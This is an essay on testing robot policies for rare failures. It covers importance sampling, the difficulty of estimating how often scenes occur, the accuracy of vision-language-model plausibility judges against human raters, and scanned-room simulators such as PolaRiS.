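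The symbol *φ* stands for everything uncertain about the environment, such as object positions or surface friction. The prior *p*₀ is the probability assigned to each environment before any testing. The policy's parameters are *θ*, the cost of the resulting run is *J*, and the cost at which a run counts as a failure is *J*\*. The bracket leaves positive numbers unchanged and compresses negative ones so they never go below −1.

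The second factor is therefore a soft test for failure. A run that falls three units short of the threshold gets a factor of about 0.05, a run exactly at the threshold gets 1, and a run far beyond it gets at most about 2.7. If *f* replaces this factor, a thousand draws from the three mug scenes would include about 909 of scene A, 91 of scene C, and probably none of scene B. A team would see the kettle problem roughly in proportion to its assumed probability.

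RADIUM's predecessor, described in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023), multiplies the prior by e^*J*, which has no upper limit. Taking logarithms gives *J* + log *p*₀, which the paper calls the risk-adjusted cost. Each additional unit of cost makes an environment 2.7 times as likely to come up, so a failure that is seven units worse can be about a thousand times rarer and still come up as often. The choice of units for *J* therefore determines how much extra harm offsets a given degree of rarity. RADIUM's ceiling limits this effect, but it also makes a disastrous failure count for little more than a marginal one. Neither formula gives expected harm exactly.

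Drawing from such a distribution is difficult because nobody can add up the product over all possible environments. Dawson and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from one environment and repeatedly proposes a small change. It generally accepts changes that raise the product and sometimes accepts changes that lower it, at rates that make it visit each environment in proportion to its product over time.

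This random walk can get stuck if failures lie in separate clusters. To avoid this, RADIUM multiplies the exponent by *τ*, which starts at 0, so the first draws come from the prior alone. It then raises *τ* gradually toward 1, which lets the draws spread out before they concentrate on failures. RADIUM also alternates between finding failures and repairing the policy, because each repair makes the old list of failures outdated.

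In one of Dawson and Fan's test problems, a robot arm pushes an object out of the way to reach another and fails if the object topples. The uncertain quantities are the object's friction and inertia and the robot's measurement errors. For each of their problems, they compared performance on the predicted failures with performance on 100,000 randomly drawn conditions. This is a good test of whether the sampler has covered the failures in the prior. It can't reveal an error in the prior itself if the random conditions are also drawn from that prior.

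### Estimating the overall failure rate from hard scenes

A company deciding whether to sell a robot needs a failure rate as well as a list of failures. Estimating that rate by simply counting failures takes many runs when failures are rare. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a failure probability near 10⁻ʳ to within about 10% takes 10ʳ⁺² runs, so a rate of one in a thousand takes 100,000 runs.

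Importance sampling reduces this cost by drawing hard scenes more often than they arise and then correcting for the change. The tester draws scenes from a distribution *q* instead of *p*, and computes

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *w*(*sᵢ*) × *Fᵢ*, with *w*(*s*) = *p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)

where *N* is the number of runs, *sᵢ* is the scene in run *i*, and *Fᵢ* is 1 if that run failed and 0 if it didn't. The weight *w* makes a failure count for less when the tester has drawn its scene more often than it arises.

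In 10,000 ordinary runs, scene C, with the kettle against the mug, would come up about 5 times and the robot would fail in about 4 of them, too few for a reliable estimate. If the tester raises the scene's share from 0.0005 to 0.05, it comes up about 500 times and the robot fails about 400 times. Each failure has a weight of 0.01, so the estimate is 400 × 0.01 / 10,000 = 0.0004, which is the correct value of *p* × *f*. The typical error falls from about 50% to about 5%. Without the weights, the tester would report a failure rate of 4% from this scene, a hundred times too high.

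The weights can also make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the tester's program wrongly rates scene A as safe and draws it only once in 50,000 runs. The scene's weight is then 1,000, and the estimate will be far too low in most test campaigns and far too high in the few where the robot fails in that scene.

The standard protection is a defensive mixture. The tester draws a fraction *α* of the scenes from a targeted distribution *g* and the rest from *p*:

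*q*(*s*) = *α* × *g*(*s*) + (1 − *α*) × *p*(*s*)

Since *q* is at least (1 − *α*) × *p*, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − *α*). If half the scenes come from *g*, the largest possible weight is 2.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability that holds with a chosen level of confidence. In one test, a car must brake to avoid the vehicle ahead. The researchers take a set of distances and speeds that would be safe if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, then simulate braking at 3. Failures occupy a small region at the edge of the set and have a total probability of 0.00845. As the number of simulations, *N*, increased, the gap between the bound and this value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, compared with 1/√*N* for the standard method.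 A hundred times as many simulations would therefore cut the gap about a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

The gain was smaller for a simulated four-rotor drone. After a million simulations, the new bound was 0.0138 and the standard one was 0.0143, while the true value was about 0.0137. The model that predicted where the drone would fail had missed some failures, so Dietrich and colleagues took only 15% of their samples from the targeted distribution.

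Missing a failure region entirely is more serious. A test problem in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) has three separate failure regions, and a sampler that missed one gave a biased estimate. Samples drawn from *p* in a defensive mixture can still land in a missed region, but only as often as in ordinary testing.

### What reweighting saved for a walking robot

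*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, walking over uneven ground. At each step, the simulator could place any of 10,000 bumps or hollows that differed in position, width and height. The robot failed if it fell, struck something hard with its body or thighs, got stuck or ran out of time.

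The original policy failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. Ordinary sampling would need about 2,800 runs to produce one failure, and about 280,000 to produce the 100 needed to estimate the failure rate with an error of 10%. He and colleagues trained a small network to predict which bumps were dangerous, sampled those bumps more often, and reweighted the results to correct for the oversampling. They used about 120,000 runs per policy.

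He et al. matched 119,920 runs between the original and final policies, and the original failed at least 681 times. Ordinary sampling would have produced about 43 failures, so guided sampling found at least 15 times as many. Collecting 681 failures by ordinary sampling would have taken about 1.9 million runs. The gain in precision may be smaller because the failures carry unequal weights. He et al. warn that testers have to check this gain against the actual weights and outcomes, and they give no figure for it.

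The comparison also shows why the weights matter. The final policy, which passes control to a specially trained network when the ground looks risky, succeeded in 681 runs where the original had failed, but failed in 335 where the original had succeeded. The raw number of failures therefore fell by at most 51%, while the weighted failure rate fell by 59%, from 3.58 to 1.47 per 10,000.

He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate, using 50 weighted trials. They estimated that the original policy failed 11.15% of the time, with a 95% interval from 6.22% to 16.72%. Fifty ordinary trials at that failure rate would give an interval about 17 points wide instead of 10.5, so matching the weighted estimate's precision would take nearly three times as many ordinary trials. This comparison may be too favourable to weighting because the weights were very uneven, with an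 effective sample size of 12.44. When a few trials dominate an average, an interval calculated by resampling those same trials can be too narrow.

### Where the probabilities come from

The main objection to all of these methods is that they take *p* as given. Dawson and Fan assume a known prior, which could come from historical records or reflect the system's operating limits. Dietrich and colleagues chose a uniform distribution for the car and a truncated bell curve for the drone. These choices are reasonable for demonstrating a method, but they aren't measurements of traffic or drone flights.

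The quadruped's failure rate has the same limitation. Ordinary sampling in that study treats every bump on the grid as equally likely, so a ten-centimetre bump is as common as one that barely rises above the floor. The rate of 3.58 failures per 10,000 runs is for ground of that kind. He and colleagues acknowledge that their pool of scenes may not match the conditions a robot meets in use. DNV, the assurance company that took part in the certification study, likewise says in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the guarantee depends on an appropriate model of normal operation.

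Homes and workplaces are especially hard to model because there is no record of where people leave everyday objects such as mugs, whereas air traffic controllers track aircraft continuously. Measuring how often robots encounter each situation in real use would help, but a company would need robots or cameras in many homes before it could judge whether its robot was ready to be used there.

A generative model can supply the missing probabilities only if its training scenes are about as common in the data as they are in the real world. *Steerable Scene Generation with Post Training and Inference-Time Search* (Pfaff, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trained a model, which it calls a scene prior, on more than 44 million scenes of five types, including breakfast tables, pantry shelves and restaurants. The scene prior is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a set of objects with positions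 and orientations. All its training scenes came from a single procedural model, a program that follows rules about which objects go where and makes random choices within them.

A model trained this way learns how often the program puts a teapot on a table, which may be very different from how often people do. For breakfast tables and restaurants, the team produced low-clutter and high-clutter versions by changing the program's settings. If one model were trained on both versions, its share of crowded tables would depend on the mix of the two in its training data. Even 44 million scenes can't correct this, because adding scenes from the same program only makes the model match that program more closely.

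The study's tests of realism also use the procedural scenes as their reference point. In one test, a classifier tries to distinguish the model's scenes from the procedural ones, and an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. Its accuracy was 52.84% for living-room shelves, so the model imitates the program very well. If the program had filled those shelves with objects that no household owns, a model that copied them equally well would have scored the same.

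Pfaff and colleagues then steered the model toward more difficult scenes. Rewarding it for adding objects produced shelves with well over 23 objects, the maximum for any training shelf. A search during generation produced a restaurant table with 34 physically stable objects, compared with a training average of 17.1. Crowded scenes are useful for testing, but a steered model no longer reproduces even the program's frequencies. It can serve as a *q* that draws hard scenes more often. Reweighting by *p*/*q* would at best recover the program's frequencies, and it would give zero weight to a shelf with more objects than the program ever places.

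Pfaff and colleagues recognise that procedural scenes may not capture the variety of real environments. They also found that increasing the number of objects too much produced scenes that no longer resembled the training data. Their method would accept scenes from real places, and a model trained on a representative sample of kitchens could provide a usable *p*. But large collections of real scenes that record the position and orientation of every small object are still scarce.

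### Whether rough probabilities are good enough

Supporters of ranking can reply that a team doesn't need exact probabilities to rank failures. Anyone can judge that a mug with its handle to the wall is more common than a mug balanced on a bottle. The difference in frequency is so large that no value of *f* could reverse the ranking of scenes A and B by expected failures.

In closer cases, the team needs to know more than which scene is rarer. The robot fails four times as often in scene C as in scene A, so scene A causes more failures only if scene C is more than four times as rare. If a spill in scene C costs fifty times as much as a mug left on the counter in scene A, scene A's failures cost more in total only if scene C is more than 200 times as rare. People may be confident that kettles seldom stand against mugs but unable to say whether "seldom" means one time in 500 or one in 5,000.

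A second reply is to use upper limits on the probabilities in place of estimates. If a scene hasn't appeared in *n* randomly chosen episodes, its probability is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A thousand episodes without scene B or C would put both below 0.003. Multiplying by *f* gives at most 285 failures per 100,000 episodes for scene B and 240 for scene C. Scene A, with 400, correctly stays first. But the limits rank scene B (the bottle) above scene C (the kettle), although the kettle causes about 400 times as many failures. Showing that the bottle scene's probability is as low as one in a million would take about three million episodes without it.

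Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, calculate a different kind of limit, the highest failure probability under any distribution within a distance *δ* of an assumed one. The distance is how far probability must move, as a root-mean-square average, to turn one distribution into the other. This limit still holds if the tester's assumed distribution is slightly wrong, but it becomes very loose for rare failures.

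Suppose a mug's position follows a bell curve around its usual place, and the robot fails when the mug is more than five standard deviations to the right. Under this assumed curve, that happens about once in 3.5 million episodes. If the true distribution may differ from the curve by a tenth of a standard deviation, Ahn and colleagues' formula gives a worst-case probability of about one in 375, more than 9,000 times as high. They prove that this gap widens as failures become rarer. For a threshold *r* standard deviations away and an allowed difference of *δ*, the worst case eventually shrinks no faster than *δ*²/*r*², whereas the assumed probability shrinks roughly as fast as e^(−*r*²/2). For the rarest failures, the worst case therefore depends mostly on *δ*, which someone also has to choose.

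The most practical reply is sensitivity analysis, in which the team varies each probability over a plausible range and checks whether the ranking changes. Counting failures alone, scene A stays ahead of scene C unless the estimate for C is more than ten times too low, and ahead of scene B unless the estimate for B is more than about 4,000 times too low. So the team can set the bottle aside and, without a complete model of the world, find out how often kettles stand against mugs, perhaps by visiting a few hundred kitchens.

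The team still has to choose the ranges, and that requires some knowledge of *p*. If the team considers a twentyfold error plausible for scene C, it can conclude only that either A or C comes first. A long list of failures with similar products may have thousands of possible orders. The analysis also covers only scenes already on the list. A scene that nobody thought to include has an assumed probability of zero, and varying the other probabilities won't reveal it.

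## The case for plausibility filters and language-model judges, and how accurate they are

A scene generator can produce thousands of scenes whose probabilities nobody can estimate even roughly, yet people can tell at a glance that some of them are absurd. Nobody knows how many kitchens contain a mug balanced on a bottle, but anyone would see that something was wrong with a kitchen that had a bathtub in front of the fridge and six kettles in the oven. Supporters of plausibility filters want testers to use this judgment. The search can look for any scene that makes the policy fail, a filter discards the scenes that people would find absurd, and the team examines the remaining failures.

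A plausibility filter replaces *p*(*s*) with a yes or no, as physical limits do, but it tests whether a scene fits what people expect of a place. It can therefore remove a scene that is stable and solvable but ridiculous. It also doesn't need a list of scenes, because the judge checks each one as it arrives.

### The checks in three filters

Liu and colleagues combine simulation with human votes. Their EnvTrap pipeline rearranges the objects in a scene so that a routine action causes harm. It builds three versions of each scene: a safe one, a trap and a control. The control contains the same objects at the same average distances and is meant to look as unusual as the trap, but the action is harmless. If a policy went wrong in the trap only because the arrangement looked strange, it should also go wrong in the control.

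The scenes must then pass the pipeline's three gates. The first runs the scene for 30 seconds without the robot, and the second tries the intended action. Together they confirm that the robot causes the harm. In the second gate, the same movements must also complete the task harmlessly in the safe version and the control. A bizarre scene could pass both gates, because they test only physics and cause.

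At the last gate, all five volunteers must find each layout a plausible place for the task. Liu and colleagues also require the volunteers' agreement to exceed 0.6 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If any version fails a gate, they discard all three and generate new ones. The finished benchmark has 143 templates.

Requiring all five volunteers to accept a layout keeps out almost everything absurd, but it also loses many layouts that nearly everyone would accept. Suppose each volunteer has a 90% chance of accepting an unusual layout, independently of the others. All five would accept it 59% of the time, whereas a majority would accept it 99% of the time. For an absurd layout that each volunteer has a 20% chance of accepting, the figures are about 0.03% and 6%. In practice, a unanimous vote would lose fewer acceptable layouts and let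 through more absurd ones than these figures suggest, because people share many of their ideas about what a kitchen looks like.

Human votes also take time. A tester with 10,000 generated scenes would need 50,000 votes, or nearly 280 hours of work at 20 seconds each. This is the main practical reason to use a model as the judge. VLMs learn from huge collections of pictures and text, so they should have learned which objects and activities belong together. A VLM judge can check the finished scene, whereas Geometric Red-Teaming used a VLM to assess plausibility only when choosing which parts of an object to deform.

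Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, use a vision-language model (VLM) both to write scenarios and to check them. They tested a mobile robot from PAL Robotics, whose robots work alongside people in places such as warehouses and offices. Their method, RVSG, starts from a requirement, such as keeping a safe distance from people, and has the VLM invent human behaviour that could make the robot violate it. They argue that a VLM's common sense helps it choose behaviour that suits the place, such as people lifting and sorting packages in a warehouse, and that this is difficult to do with search algorithms.

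The VLM first describes a scenario in words. It then gives each simulated person a task and a path, choosing the path's points from a map grid that leaves out obstructed points. As a validity check, the VLM examines whether each person's task matches the scenario description and whether the person can follow the path. If it finds a problem, it changes the task and updates the path. Finally, it writes the result in a format that the simulator can run. After the run, the program returns measurements such as the smallest distance between the robot and a person, and the VLM uses them to write a more effective scenario.

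This check can catch a person who is supposed to be filling shelves but whose path never goes near one. It is less likely to catch a scenario that was far-fetched from the start, because the VLM compares the details with its own description. If the VLM is wrong about how people behave in warehouses, the same error can affect both the scenario and the check. Wu and colleagues have a person review the VLM's description of the building for invented or misread details, but this happens before the VLM writes any scenarios.

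The most impressive filter results come from *RoboTrustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests models that take a photograph and an instruction and generate a video of a robot carrying it out. In one experiment, the VLM Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking checked each request before the video model ran. It rejected 98 of 101 "adversarial" requests (97%) and 198 of 228 "counterfactual" ones (87%).

Li and colleagues asked the VLM whether the instruction was feasible and safe, so neither figure measures how well it recognises an implausible scene. In their benchmark, an adversarial request tells the robot to damage something or hurt someone, and a counterfactual one is physically impossible or conflicts with the photograph, for example by naming an object that isn't there. The photographs come from DROID, the collection of real robot demonstrations, and the team edited only 6% of them. An instruction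 to smash a plate in an ordinary kitchen is unsafe, but the scene is plausible. A tester might want to keep such requests to check that the robot refuses them.

The two percentages also cover only requests that the filter should reject, so a program that rejected everything would score 100% on both groups. The benchmark has another 878 requests that are feasible, and the figures don't include the share of those that the filter would wrongly reject.

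The share of plausible scenes a filter accepts can matter more than the share of implausible scenes it rejects. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 scenes, of which 300 are plausible, and a filter rejects 97% of the implausible ones. If it accepts 90% of the plausible scenes, the team keeps 270 of them along with 21 implausible ones. If it accepts only 20%, the team loses 240 plausible scenes and keeps 60, and the same 21 implausible ones make up about a quarter of the remaining tests.

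### How closely judges agree with people

Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy by comparing it with human raters. *SceneCritic* (Sengupta, Ao and Cascante-Bonilla, 2026) did this for two automatic judges of room layouts. One was a VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored rendered pictures of the rooms. The other was a rule-based program that read each object's size, position and orientation directly from the layout. Sixteen annotators compared pairs of layouts on whether the objects made sense together, whether they faced the right way and whether they overlapped.

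In easy rooms, the VLM agreed with people in 59% of comparisons and the rules agreed in 94%. In complex rooms, the VLM agreed in 47% and the rules in 83%. Random guessing would give 50%. The annotators agreed with one another more often in complex rooms than in easy ones (91% versus 82%), so unclear human preferences don't explain why the VLM did worse there.

The study is small, however. At each level of difficulty, it compared four methods of producing layouts in six pairs on three criteria, for a total of 18 comparisons. With so few, the VLM's 59% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one-third to four-fifths. Each method also appears in half of the comparisons, so misjudging one method can make several comparisons wrong. In easy rooms, for example, the VLM gave the LayoutGPT method a score of 100 and the Holodeck method 25, although at least 14 of the 16 annotators preferred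 Holodeck on every criterion. The rules are probably the better judge of these layouts, but the percentages could change a lot in a larger study.

The VLM's scores were also unstable. It gave the same piano room 75% from one viewpoint and 55% from another. When Sengupta and colleagues had it score the same top-down pictures of one set of layouts twice, its average score for whether the objects made sense rose from 51 to 60. A filter with a pass mark of 55 would have rejected the average layout the first time and accepted it the second.

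In *Code4Scene*, Ye, Mantri and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement. In some of their benchmark's tasks, a coding agent builds a scene in a game engine from a written prompt. An automatic scorer checks the scene against requirements from the prompt, 58 on average, and also judges the scene as a whole. It combines measurements from the engine with a VLM's assessment of pictures, including close-ups of the relevant objects.

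On four prompts set aside for this check, the scorer's choice between two scenes matched an individual annotator's 79.4% of the time, while two annotators matched each other 81.0% of the time. The scorer's choice also matched the annotators' combined ranking on 86.9% of 84 pairs.

The scorer is therefore almost as close to an individual annotator as another annotator is, but a better scorer could still do better. Suppose each annotator picks the consensus choice with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with probability

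*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

which equals 0.81 when *q* is about 0.89. A scorer that always picked the consensus choice would match individual annotators 89% of the time. One that matches them 79.4% of the time should pick the consensus choice about 87% of the time, which is very close to the 86.9% that Ye and colleagues report.

They call this internal validation because they had used all 16 prompts, including these four, while exploring earlier versions of the scorer. They also tried fitting its weights to the annotators' choices on the other 12 prompts. The scorer's agreement with individual annotators rose from 76.7% to 80.8% on those 12 prompts but fell from 79.4% to 76.2% on the four test prompts. With so few prompts, the fitting probably picked up quirks of those scenes.

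A high score on this benchmark mainly means that a scene fits its prompt and passes some physical checks. A scene with a mug balanced on a bottle can score well if that is what the prompt describes.

Li and colleagues had three people rate each of 1,260 generated videos from 1 to 5 for realism, meaning whether it resembled real footage and followed physical laws. GPT-5.4 rated the videos on the same scale, using 20 still frames from each. The rank correlation between its realism scores and people's was 0.20, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation between people was 0.57. GPT-5.4 was far better at judging whether the robot had completed the task. Its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's, compared with 0.65 between people.

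GPT-5.4 was also lenient. People gave videos from Kling-v2.6, the video model with the best human ratings, an average realism score of 0.61 for normal instructions and 0.37 for counterfactual ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's averages were 0.79 and 0.78. People rated only a sample of the benchmark, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, gave Kling's videos an average of 1.000 for both kinds of instruction, so a filter based on those scores would have rejected almost nothing.

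Some judges make the opposite mistake and report failures that aren't there. *RoboGaze* (2026) asked VLMs to report every failure in generated videos of robots, such as a hand passing through a cup. Human annotators had found nothing wrong with 210 of the 914 videos. On average, eight VLMs told to reason step by step reported failures in 83% of these clean videos, so a tester who discarded every video with a reported failure would lose most of the good ones.

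The system in *RoboGaze* raised this average to 85% with the same VLMs. It first records what the task requires and what the scene contains. It then uses separate prompts to check for particular types of failure in the parts of the video where each type is most relevant. Finally, a critic step re-examines each suspected failure and accepts it, rejects it or merges it with another report of the same event. Senior annotators reached 93% on the same measure for a smaller set of videos.

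The critic step prevents many false alarms but makes the system miss a few real faults. When the researchers removed it from the version based on one VLM, Gemma4-31B, the share of clean videos the system correctly passed fell from 86% to 21%, while the share of severe failures it caught rose from 91% to 94%. This trade-off is probably acceptable in a filter for generated scenes, where letting through one bad scene wastes some of the team's time.

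### Why the results differ

The four studies gave their judges different questions, evidence and ways to answer.

| Study | Question | What the automatic judge used | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sengupta and colleagues | Are the objects well chosen and well arranged? | Pictures for the VLM, object positions and sizes for the rules | Scores, which the study turned into choices between pairs |
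| Ye and colleagues | Does the scene fit its prompt? | Engine measurements, overview pictures and close views | Scores, which the study turned into choices between pairs |
| Li and colleagues | Does the video resemble real footage? | 20 frames from each video | A score from 1 to 5 |
| *RoboGaze* | Which failures does the video show? | Frames from the video, the instruction and the starting scene | A list of failures |

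Much of the gap in accuracy between judges of static scenes probably comes from the evidence each one is given. In a picture, a sofa can hide a table, and a chair may seem to face a desk from one side but not from another. A program that reads the coordinates avoids both problems. A judge with better evidence than people have can also disagree with them and be right. The annotators for Ye and colleagues saw four overview pictures of each scene, while the scorer also had measurements and close views, so it could detect faults that the overview pictures didn't show.

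Choosing between two scenes is also easier than deciding whether one scene is acceptable. If a judge adds 20 points to every score, it still picks the same winner from each pair, but a filter with a fixed pass mark will let in far more scenes. So a tester can't work out from 79% agreement on pairs how many scenes a filter would wrongly accept or reject. Agreement also depends on which pairs the researchers choose, since nearly any judge can tell a neat bedroom from a heap of furniture.

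The wording of the question can push errors in either direction. A VLM asked to list failures tends to find some, while one asked for a mark out of five may give nearly everything a good one. Adding information to the prompt helps reduce false alarms. *RoboGaze* gave Gemma4-31B its full list of failure types, a description of the starting scene and examples of acceptable behaviour in a single prompt, and the share of clean videos the model correctly judged clean rose from 11% to 58%. A tester therefore needs to measure both kinds of error with the exact prompt and pass mark that the filter will use.

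### Earlier tests on images and driving scenarios

Before VLMs were widely available, Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared automated validators with human judgment in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They asked 220 people to assess images that programs had generated to test image classifiers. The validators matched the human verdicts 78% of the time but had more trouble with detailed images. The validators looked for images unlike the training data, which is a risky basis for a filter in adversarial testing because failures are often most common in such scenes.

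*Reality Bites* (2024), by several of the researchers who later developed RVSG, tested whether language models would recognise driving scenarios as realistic. The team selected 64 scenarios that they considered realistic and made small changes to produce 512 more, which should have been realistic too. GPT-3.5 gave the most robust answers, ahead of Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B, and the road and the weather affected the results. In 2025 the group released DriveRLR, which applies the same kind of test to other language models, and found that newer models also differed in robustness.

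These driving studies measure how often realistic scenarios are wrongly rejected, which the RoboTrustBench filter figures leave out. If every scenario in the test is realistic, every rejection is a mistake, but a model that accepted everything would get a perfect score. The original scenarios also came from a simulator, so the standard of realism was the researchers' judgement, not a record of events on real roads.

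### Typical scenes and frequent scenes

Agreement with people shows that a judge has learned their sense of what is typical, meaning how closely a scene matches their idea of such a place. Typicality is only a rough guide to how often a scene occurs. The wrapped mugs on moving day are plausible but rare, while a saucepan on the floor under a dripping pipe looks odd in a picture even though household leaks are fairly common.

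Models may be more biased toward typical scenes than people are, because they are trained mainly on pictures that people chose to publish. People often tidy a room before they photograph it, and shops furnish rooms to sell furniture, so these pictures often leave out the mess that someone in an untidy house sees every day.

SceneCritic's rules show how such a preference can enter even a filter based on counts. Sengupta and colleagues counted how often object types appear together in 6,813 professionally designed rooms, 1,511 scans of real indoor spaces and 61,530 annotated photographs. A pair of types fails the plausibility rule if each appears in no more than 1% of the scenes that contain the other. The rules also penalise an object whose size is more than five centimetres outside the range covering the middle 90% of its type, although many real objects must be that large or small.

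These deductions do little harm when the rule is used to score generators, because one unusual pair barely changes a room's total. They would do much more harm in a filter that rejected every room with a failed pair. The database covers 79 types of object, which form 3,081 pairs. Suppose 500 of those pairs fail the rule, but each still appears in one real room in a thousand. If they appear independently, about 39% of real rooms contain at least one, and the filter would reject all of those rooms even though the rule correctly identifies each pair as rare.

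A VLM judge could cause the same loss without anyone noticing. The thousand kinds of scene discussed earlier each arise only once in 10,000 episodes, but together they account for a tenth of a robot's episodes. A judge might reject all of them as odd, and annotators who saw them one at a time might agree each time. The study would then report perfect agreement, even though the filter had removed that tenth from the tests.

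One way to reduce this risk is to ask the judge whether a scene could happen, rather than whether it looks normal, and to require an explanation of how it came about. A mug balanced on a bottle is easier to accept if a child has been stacking things. RVSG partly does this by having the VLM describe a situation before it places anyone in it. However, a language model can invent an explanation for almost any scene, including six kettles in an oven. Someone still has to judge whether the explanation is likely, which requires knowing how often such things happen, and the filter was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

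A more dependable precaution is to keep the rejected scenes and have a person check those with the worst outcomes. If a filter rejects 700 of 1,000 scenes and the robot does something dangerous in 5% of the rejected ones, the person has 35 scenes to check. The team still saves most of the review time and has a chance to recover an odd scene that matters.

### Testing a judge on real but odd scenes

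The human comparisons in SceneCritic, Code4Scene, RoboTrustBench and RoboGaze all used generated scenes or videos, so they can't show how a judge would treat a strange scene that really occurred. A researcher could test that by mixing real but strange scenes with generated ones and hiding which are which.

The researcher would take perhaps 2,000 random moments from the places where the robot will work and have people pick out the oddest 200. The researcher would then rebuild these scenes in the simulator with the same kinds of object models and lighting as the generated scenes, so that a judge couldn't separate the two groups by the quality of the graphics. The test set would also include ordinary real scenes, generated scenes that people find just as odd as the 200 real ones, and scenes with deliberate errors. The judge would assess all of them with its usual prompt and pass mark.

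Suppose a filter or judge accepts 95% of the ordinary real scenes, 40% of the odd real ones and 40% of the equally odd generated ones. It would then be responding to oddness, with no further ability to tell what happens in real homes. If it accepted 80% of the odd real scenes but still 40% of the generated ones, it would be detecting something about real homes that the oddness ratings don't capture. With 200 scenes per group, an acceptance rate of 40% would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points.

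Because the original moments are a random sample, the researcher could also estimate how much of the robot's operating time the filter excludes. In the first case, odd scenes make up 10% of real moments and the judge rejects 60% of those scenes, which removes 6% of all moments. The judge also rejects 5% of the remaining 90%, which removes another 4.5%. The filter would therefore exclude 10.5% of what the robot encounters, and more than half of that would be odd scenes.

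Human raters could assess the same set. If they also rejected many of the odd real scenes, agreement with people would be a poor target for a judge, and developers would do better to train and tune it on scenes known to have occurred. Either purpose would require recordings from homes and workplaces that nobody had tidied for the camera.

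## The case for building scenes from real places, camera images and accident records

Some engineers build tests from scans of real rooms, photographs of a robot's workspace or accident reports. This leaves them less to prove about whether a scene is realistic. If a language model invents a kitchen with forty objects, someone has to judge whether all forty could plausibly be there together. A camera image of a real kitchen shows that its objects were there together at least once, so a tester who adds a pair of scissors has to justify only that addition.

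A recording of a scene shows that *p*(*s*) is above zero, but not how large it is. If someone changes the scene, the recording no longer proves this for the new version. A scan, image or report also never contains everything a test needs, so a model or a person has to supply the rest.

### From a scanned room to a simulated test

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a short video of a room into a simulation. The user puts a printed calibration board in the room and films the room for two to five minutes, moving the camera slowly. Because the board's pattern has a known size, the system can calculate the room's true scale. It also compares the frames to work out where the camera was in each one.

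The program then represents the room as many small blobs called Gaussian splats. PolaRiS uses flat splats that look like soft-edged discs, each with its own position, orientation, size, colour and opacity. The program draws the discs as they would look from each camera position, compares the result with the real frame, and adjusts the discs to reduce the difference. Once the pictures match, it can draw the room from angles that the camera never recorded. Many current policies need this because they use a camera on the robot's wrist, whose view changes as the arm moves. Earlier simulators that used a fixed photograph as the background could not provide this changing view.

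Splats have no solid surface, so a mug would fall through a table made of them. The program also extracts a mesh, which the physics simulator uses to compute contacts, while the splats supply the pictures. The user films the robot separately, and the program attaches each of the robot's splats to the part of the arm it depicts, so they move with the joints.

For movable objects, the user takes a few photographs and an image-to-3D model generates the whole object, including any sides the photographs don't show. The user then places the objects in the room with a graphical editor and defines what counts as success, for example a cup resting on a cutting board. Users can estimate the objects' masses, but contact properties such as friction stay at the simulator's defaults. A new scene usually takes less than 20 minutes of human work and less than an hour in total.

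### How closely scanned scenes match hardware

Researchers check such a simulator by running several policies both in simulation and on a real robot. They usually report two measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how close the scores come to lying on a straight line when each policy's simulated score is plotted against its real one:

*r* = Σ(*Rᵢ* − *R̄*)(*Sᵢ* − *S̄*) / √(Σ(*Rᵢ* − *R̄*)² × Σ(*Sᵢ* − *S̄*)²)

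Here *Rᵢ* is the real score of policy *i*, *Sᵢ* is its simulated score, and *R̄* and *S̄* are the averages. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the errors in ranking are. For each policy, it takes all the other policies that the simulation ranks on the wrong side of it, and finds the largest real difference in score. It then averages these differences over all *N* policies:

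MMRV = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*| × *Vᵢⱼ*

where *Vᵢⱼ* is 1 if the simulation puts policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 30% of the time on hardware, and the simulation swaps the first two. Their violations are 0.2 each and the third policy's is 0, so the MMRV is about 0.13. A perfect ranking scores 0.

Jain and colleagues rebuilt six real scenes in simulation and scored each policy on how far it got through the task, using 20 runs per scene on hardware and 50 in simulation. The correlation between simulated and hardware scores averaged 0.9 across scenes, with a low of 0.81. The simulated scores also correlated at 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, a large benchmark on real robots. By comparison, nearly all of these policies succeeded between 90% and 95% of the time in LIBERO, although their performance on hardware ranged from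 poor to good.

To achieve this, PolaRiS had to briefly fine-tune every policy before testing. The fine-tuning used a mixture of 90% real data and 10% simulated data, with about 350 demonstrations from 15 other scanned scenes. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. The policy tested in simulation therefore differs slightly from the one developers started with.

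Simulated images seem to be the main reason the policy performs worse in simulation. Jain and colleagues found that one policy's performance didn't drop when it saw real images and only the arm's movement was simulated, but fell by about 25% across three tasks when it saw simulated images while the real arm moved. They suspect the cause is small visual differences, such as missing shadows between objects. An adversarial tester who skipped the fine-tuning could easily mistake such a simulator artefact for a weakness in the policy.

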